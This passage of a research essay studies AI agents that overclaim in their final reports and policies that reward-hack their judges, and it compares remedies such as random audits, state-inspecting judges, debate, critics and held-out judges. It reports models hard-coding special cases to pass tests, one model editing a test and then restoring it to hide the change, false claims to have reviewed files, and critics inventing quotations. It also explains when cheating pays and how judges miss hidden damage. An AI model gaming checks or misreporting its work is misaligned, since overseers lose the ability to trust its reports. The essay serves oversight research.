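After each run, Ghosh asked the model for a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models disclosed the special case in all 55 reports, and a judge who read only the reports caught every cheat. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. A closing report can therefore be very informative to a judge when the agent writes it candidly, but it may become less so if training penalizes agents for what they admit.

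The finished files were sometimes less informative than the report. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and then restored the original file. Comparing the files before and after the run would have shown the test unchanged. The edit appeared only in Ghosh's log of every tool call.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of the longest task Sol can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

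### Possible reasons for overclaiming

If a grader relies on the closing report, training may reward the appearance of completion, because a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims success. Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible and note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also describe a subtler version, in which the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did what they reported. Training then could not have rewarded doing the work over merely claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks.

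In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a coding model on an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. The model's score on those tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12. This supports the general mechanism by which rewarding a model based on a partial view of its work can produce work that only looks finished, but the experiment used tests with deliberate loopholes, not written reports.

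According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's remedy for o3 was to train on impossible tasks and reward honest admissions of failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. The training may not have generalized from impossible tasks to tedious ones, or something other than reward may be responsible for the misleading reviews.

Saving effort is a good explanation for why an agent leaves files unread, since reading takes many steps and training may favor short runs. But it doesn't explain well why the agent falsely claims to have read them, because admitting that it skipped some would take only a sentence.

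Agents may also imitate human reports. People who write that they reviewed every file have usually done it, but a model can learn to write the sentence without doing the work. In a separate pilot of 40 runs, Ghosh found five in which Sonnet's first command wrote both the program and a report that the tests had passed, before any test had run. The tests then failed, and the model corrected all five reports. Writing the success report first looks like imitation, although a model that had learned to please a grader might do the same.

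The last possibility is that agents lose track of what they have done. Adding a special case takes a single edit in a short session, and the models always disclosed it when asked. An unopened file leaves no event in the record, so an agent would have to work out which of many files had never been opened, perhaps after subagents had done some of the reading. This difference could explain why the reports were much more candid in Ghosh's study than in OverclaimBench, but the studies also used different models, tasks and requests. However, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. If agents were only losing count of a few files, most false claims should have come from nearly complete reviews.

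### Evidence that could separate them

All of these explanations predict that a finished model will skip a file and still report confidently, and several may be true at once. Developers have evidence that outsiders lack. They could take one incomplete review, write two reports of it that differ only in whether they admit the gap, and score both with the grader used in training. If the report that admits the gap consistently scores lower, the incentive to overclaim is real. If it scores the same or higher, the simplest version of the reward explanation is wrong. Developers could also check the training tasks for cases in which an agent's claim did not match its work.

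Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would help test whether it learned to overclaim by imitation. If a copy trained only on written examples already overclaimed as often as the final model, imitation would be enough to explain the behavior. If the rate rose during reinforcement learning, reward would be the more likely cause.

A controlled experiment could go further by training two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same length limits. The first copy's grader would receive only the closing report, while the second's would also receive an automatic list of the files the agent had opened. The second copy would probably read more files, which would make its remaining incomplete reviews hard to compare with the first copy's. To avoid this problem, researchers could give both copies the same half-finished reviews and ask only for the report. They could also train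 another copy without pressure to keep runs short, to test whether saving effort explains the behavior. If it explains only the skipped files, this copy should read more files but describe a half-finished review no more honestly.

Loss of context is the easiest explanation to test, because the test requires no training. Just before an agent writes its report, a program could show it a list of files, each marked as opened or not opened. If most false claims disappeared, poor tracking would be a large part of the cause. A comparison group would need to see the same list without the marks, since the list might also hint that someone is checking. Ghosh found that adding the sentence "This session is recorded" to Sonnet's instructions cut its cheats from 22 to 6 on the same 60 tasks.

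## Trials of remedies

Suppose an agent hands in a 100-page report and a judge can read only five pages. If the judge always reads the first five, the other 95 can get worse during training without lowering the score. If the judge picks five at random after the report is finished, any page may affect the score. How much random selection helps depends on the flaw.

| Flaw in the report | Chance that five random pages reveal it |
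|---|---|
| One bad page | 5% |
| 40 bad pages | 92.7% |
| Two contradictory pages, with all five pages judged together | 0.2% |
| Two contradictory pages, with each page judged separately | 0% |

If the judge picks 5 of the 100 pages at random, the chance that it misses all 40 bad ones is 60/100 × 59/99 × 58/98 × 57/97 × 56/96, or about 7.3 percent. To find the contradiction, it has to pick both of the pages involved, and the chance of that is 5/100 × 4/99, or about 0.2 percent. A judge that scores pages one at a time can pick both and still find nothing wrong, because each page is fine by itself.

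Random checks are therefore good at measuring general quality and poor at finding an isolated flaw. A large penalty can make up for a small chance of detection. Cheating pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty,

where the penalty is everything the agent loses if the judge catches it. To deter one bad page, the penalty has to be at least 20 times the gain. A fixed penalty works less well against cheating on a large scale. An agent that writes 40 bad pages gains 40 times as much, but its chance of detection is only about 18.5 times as high, so the penalty would have to be 43 times the gain from one page. Charging for each bad page found avoids this, because the expected penalty then grows in step with the number of bad pages. If the judge scores pages separately, no penalty deters the contradiction, because the chance of detection is zero.

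The same condition applies even if the policy doesn't calculate anything, because training averages rewards over many outputs and makes the less rewarding ones rarer. But 19 out of 20 checks miss a single bad page, so training may need many examples before the penalty has much effect.

All of this depends on the checks being unpredictable. The digital organisms that stopped copying themselves whenever they met a test's fixed inputs had adapted to a predictable check. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds some unpredictability into a judge of motion in video. The judge follows points picked at random from the first frame instead of a fixed grid, so a generator can't satisfy it by moving only certain points. Random checks let a judge see parts of the output it would otherwise miss, but they don't make it better at recognizing flaws in the parts it sees.

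### Judging parts together

A judge must see both pages to find a contradiction between them. A 100-page report has 4,950 pairs of pages, and a sample of five pages contains only ten of them. The judge would have to read 71 random pages to have an even chance of seeing a particular pair. Joint judging is therefore most practical when there are few parts, or when someone already knows which parts belong together. This is true of the sides of a 3D object and of neighboring video frames, where the entropy remedy and the motion-aware judge had some of their success.

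In a rare direct comparison, Arnesen and colleagues tested separate and joint judging on questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. A model wrote a case for each of two answers, quoting from the story. The judge chose the right answer 72 percent of the time when it scored the cases separately and the researchers combined the scores, 75 percent when it read both cases together, and 68 percent when it saw a case for only one answer. Most of the improvement over a single case therefore came from having evidence for both answers, and the rest came from reading the cases together.

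Showing a judge two outputs side by side can also make it easier to fool. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. Reward hacking set in faster when the judge compared two rival solutions than when it scored one at a time, because its preference depended on things other than correctness. Each solution was right or wrong by itself, so the information the judge lacked was not about how the two related, and comparing them may have made differences in style more important.

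### Judges that choose what to open

A judge of a working agent can't open every file, but it can decide which ones are worth opening. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this with an AI judge that looked for harm. They kept the model and the list of harms the same and changed only the evidence:

- The record judge read the agent's instructions, its actions and its final message.
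- The state judge had tools to inspect the environment the agent left behind, such as its files and browser data, but didn't receive the record.
- The combined judge had the tools and the record.

The researchers illustrate why the environment matters with an agent that emails a presentation to the group its user named. The record looks routine, and only a judge that looks up the group's members would find that one is outside the company.

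The experiments covered harmful file operations, harmful actions in a browser, and OS-Harm, a benchmark of human-labelled recordings of computer use. The record and state judges both gave a verdict on 127 confirmed harms.

| Which judge caught the harm | Number of harms |
|---|---|
| Both | 66 |
| State judge only | 33 |
| Record judge only | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

The state judge caught 78 percent and the record judge 60 percent. Together they caught 86 percent, counting every case that at least one of them flagged. The state judge's advantage was largest in the browser, where it caught 95 percent and the record judge 23 percent, but on OS-Harm it did slightly worse than the record judge. Some harms leave no trace in the environment, for example when an agent obeys a malicious instruction without changing anything. In one case, the state judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had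 never existed.

On OS-Harm, the combined judge caught 69 percent of the harms, while the two separate judges caught 77 percent between them. In the other two environments, the difference was only one or two cases. The combined judge also investigated less, making an average of 7.4 calls to gather evidence over the same 150 OS-Harm runs, compared with 18.5 for the state judge. A judge that is given an account of what happened apparently checks it less, which is a reason to keep an agent's report away from one of its judges.

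Setia and colleagues also had agents carry out identical actions under differently worded instructions. When the instructions described the action as authorized, the record judge caught one of six harms, down from four. The state judge caught all six each time. With so few runs, the drop could be chance, but the wording could not have misled the state judge, which had no access to it.

Opening more evidence has drawbacks. Flagging a run whenever either judge flagged it raised false alarms from 6 to 15 out of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs. The state judge also reached no verdict in 26 of 75 browser runs and cost about 1.7 times as much per run as the combined judge. These experiments tested the judges on finished runs and didn't train an agent against them. During training, an agent could learn to leave its damage in places the judge seldom opens.

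### Debate over six pixels

An opponent can also choose what the judge sees. Someone who has read the whole 100-page report can point to its one bad page, or put the two contradictory pages side by side. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two agents state their answers and take turns making arguments, and a judge decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such debates, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

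"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognize a digit from six random nonblank pixels and then frozen. It was right 59.4 percent of the time on such pixels. In the debates, two players saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to reveal.

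| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar's claim not fixed | Debate, claims fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Fixing the claims in advance makes such a difference because the honest player then knows which lie to refute. Without this rule, the liar wins if the judge favors any of the nine wrong digits, so the honest player's pixels have to help rule out all nine at once. If the liar has committed to calling a 7 a 1, the honest player can reveal pixels from the top bar of the 7. The liar could still choose any lie, and the researchers counted a picture as a win for honesty only if the honest player beat all nine lies.

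The lies that still worked were mostly about 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because players could reveal only pixels with ink. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 may be a blank space where an 8 would have a line, and the honest player couldn't show it. Debate therefore can't make up for evidence that the rules keep from the judge.

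The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge to score them. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when both sides play well, but not of whether training would produce such players.

### Debates about text

Early trials with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read one argument for each of two answers and were no more accurate than without them. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. In the version with the weaker incentive to abstain, judges were right about 72 percent of the time with arguments and 75 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. These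 judges could also search the story for a few minutes, and everyone received relevant excerpts, so the arguments may have added little they couldn't already see.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges who could not read the story they were asked about. They saw only what the debaters wrote and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies.

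The debaters were people, many of them from a university debate team. When GPT-4 took their place, debate did no better than consultancy. In 46 percent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest side had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, so the judge didn't see it either. In 33 percent, the judge had ended the debate too soon.

Training the debaters can help. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model to debate copies of itself, the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, even though the model was rewarded for winning rather than for being right. The trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than before training. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted less, although that trend was barely significant.

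The opponent's replies seem to have contributed little. Judges were right 77 percent of the time in debates, only slightly more often than when they read two cases written independently. Single-round debates, which left no room for replies, worked as well as two-round debates. The benefit in this experiment came mostly from more evidence on both sides rather than from exposing lies.

If debate works mainly by supplying evidence, it should help less when the judge already has all of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found roughly this with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate was better than having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the source text, but results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding.

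### When the error is in plain view

A judge may see the whole answer and still miss what is wrong with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic helps, using programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, the critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's decisions for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. It made no difference for the other two pairs.

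In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairs were too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general ability. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, so one may be enough.

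People don't always respond to debate as AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing only one side didn't help. The improvement is real, but guessing would give 50 percent, and the study was designed so that about half of the participants started with a wrong belief. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

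A debater can also exploit a judge's cognitive biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes experiments with debates designed to trigger known biases. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, so confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts need review.

### Training against a critic

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that an opponent can reduce reward hacking during training. The judge was frozen and saw the complete written solution to each mathematics problem, but not the correct answer. In ordinary training, the policy soon learned to influence the judge by adding comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training.

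In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point difference is small. More importantly, accuracy stayed close to its peak with the critic, but without one it declined as the reward kept rising. Developers who have no correct answers to check against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

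But the critic learned to hack the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Software that marks genuine quotations, as in the debates about stories, would make this harder. Training also took more steps, partly because only half of each batch was used to improve the solutions.

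### Judges that change during training

Some remedies keep the judge's partial view of the output and change how training uses it. One is to model what the human believes about the unseen part. Another is to retrain the judge as the policy changes, so that it learns to recognize the policy's latest exploits.

The video experiments in *CoRe* show that retraining the judge isn't enough on its own. The judge was learning to tell generated videos from real ones, and it received fresh examples throughout. The generator's videos moved more at first, and Dynamic Degree, the measure of motion, rose from 68.06 to 89.67 by step 300. But by step 750 it had fallen to 19.44, and the videos were almost still. With a higher learning rate, the same collapse happened by step 450.

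CoRe's full method also anchors the judge and the generator to real videos. The judge learns from good real videos, poor real videos and the generator's latest videos. Without the poor real ones, the judge could separate real from generated videos by harmless traces of the generator and learn nothing about quality. The generator has to keep its videos close to good real ones in the judge's internal features. With these anchors, Dynamic Degree was 86.72 at step 600. The paper's fuller results give 81.9 and 84.7 at the same step for two strengths of the anchor, but all three figures are far above 19.44.

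It is less certain that the anchored version would stay stable. The slower run without anchors still scored 77.78 at step 400 and collapsed only later, while the results for the full method end at step 600. Image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.40, and subjects changed appearance slightly more between frames. Training took only about eight hours on one graphics processor.

SHIFT combines retraining with a better view. Ye and colleagues' judge receives estimates of how each part of the picture moves and the paths of the tracked points. It learns to distinguish real motion from generated motion, and the researchers keep updating it on the generator's newest videos. They tested the updates separately:

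| Version of SHIFT | Appearance | Motion Score | Distance from real videos (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without updates to the judge | 82.48 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| With updates to the judge | 83.63 | 4.35 | 401.76 |
| Generator before training | 83.68 | 4.39 | 395.87 |

Updating the judge prevented most of the damage, but the trained generator was no better than the untrained one on any of these measures. In the main experiment, which used different settings, SHIFT slightly improved some measures and took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the Motion Score to 2.69, so preventing that loss is useful even without a gain.

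Both methods need a supply of real videos for comparison. They would be harder to apply to an agent's closing reports, because nobody has a large collection of reports known to be honest. Training a judge on new examples also can't help it detect something it isn't shown.

### Limits on optimization

Developers can also optimize less, by ending training early, choosing the best of a few samples instead of many, or penalizing a policy for moving far from its starting point. These limits give the policy fewer chances to reach outputs the judge overrates, but the judge still sees only part of each output.

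A rare loophole that goes unexploited in a short training run may be exploited in a longer one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates the risk by multiplying how often a policy produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. If 4 percent of answers contain a trick and the judge accepts it 10 percent of the time, training in the paper's set-up rewards it about once per step, or 300 times in 300 steps. Policies had exploited a judge with a deliberate weakness at about this scale. For another judge, the rate was below 0.17 per step, or at most about 50 times in 300 steps, which the researchers considered too rare to justify a training run. At 0.17 per step, it would take almost 1,800 steps for the trick to be rewarded 300 times.

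Choosing a limit is difficult. CoRe's developers argue that training against a frozen judge leads to either rapid exploitation or very little learning. Without a penalty for moving away from real videos, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, and the videos had collapsed by step 100. With the penalty, they report that the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. But their table for a run with this penalty shows the reward rising while motion falls, so a penalty can also lead to slow exploitation.

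A limit can be part of the reward instead. In CoRe, the reward stops increasing once the generated video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, which happened in 44 percent of training steps. Dynamic Degree was 69.4 with this relative target, close to where it started, but fell to 56.9 with a fixed high target that the generator never reached. The relative target works because the real video's score is a sensible place to stop, but it doesn't protect a quality that gets worse before the generator reaches the target.

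### Held-out judges

A held-out judge takes no part in training and scores the results afterwards. If the training judge's score rises and the held-out judge's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. If both scores rise, that is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the training judge, because both judges may make the same mistake. A held-out judge that catches 90 percent of bad answers in an ordinary test may catch none of the bad answers that optimization produces, if it accepts them for the same reason as the training judge.

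Using a judge from a different developer doesn't guarantee different errors. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou in which training a policy on school mathematics raised its judge's approval rate while the policy's accuracy stayed flat. The policy's errors also fooled judges from other model families. Zhou's judge had no correct answer to compare with, and switching to another model that also lacks one adds no new evidence. The paper reports the same pattern for policies trained against separate frozen judges.

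A similar case comes from video generation. Ye and colleagues checked their results with several measures, including Fréchet Video Distance, a standard measure of how closely generated videos resemble real ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, it improved from 395.87 to 322.81, while the share of videos with substantial motion fell from 0.67 to 0.33. The measure depends mostly on how individual frames look and is not very sensitive to motion. A developer who relied on it as the held-out judge would have concluded that training had gone well.

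Held-out judges catch tricks that work on only one judge. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o score the models they had trained against a different judge. The two judges' results correlated at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the models that argued without an opponent, which suggests that the latter had learned to exploit peculiarities of the training judge. The high correlation for the debaters doesn't establish that the judges were right, since neither could read the story.

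Giving a second judge different evidence is a better safeguard than using a different model. Setia and colleagues' record and state judges used the same model but missed different harms because they saw different evidence. On OS-Harm, setting aside the runs on which the two judges disagreed reduced the error rate from 20 to 15 percent and still left verdicts on 84 percent of the runs. People could then review the runs that were set aside.

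A held-out judge also loses its independence when developers use it to select models. If they train 50 versions of a model and release the one the judge scores highest, they have done best-of-N selection using its scores, and the winner may be the version that happens to exploit the judge's errors. They need another check for the final choice, such as fully inspecting a few outputs picked at random.
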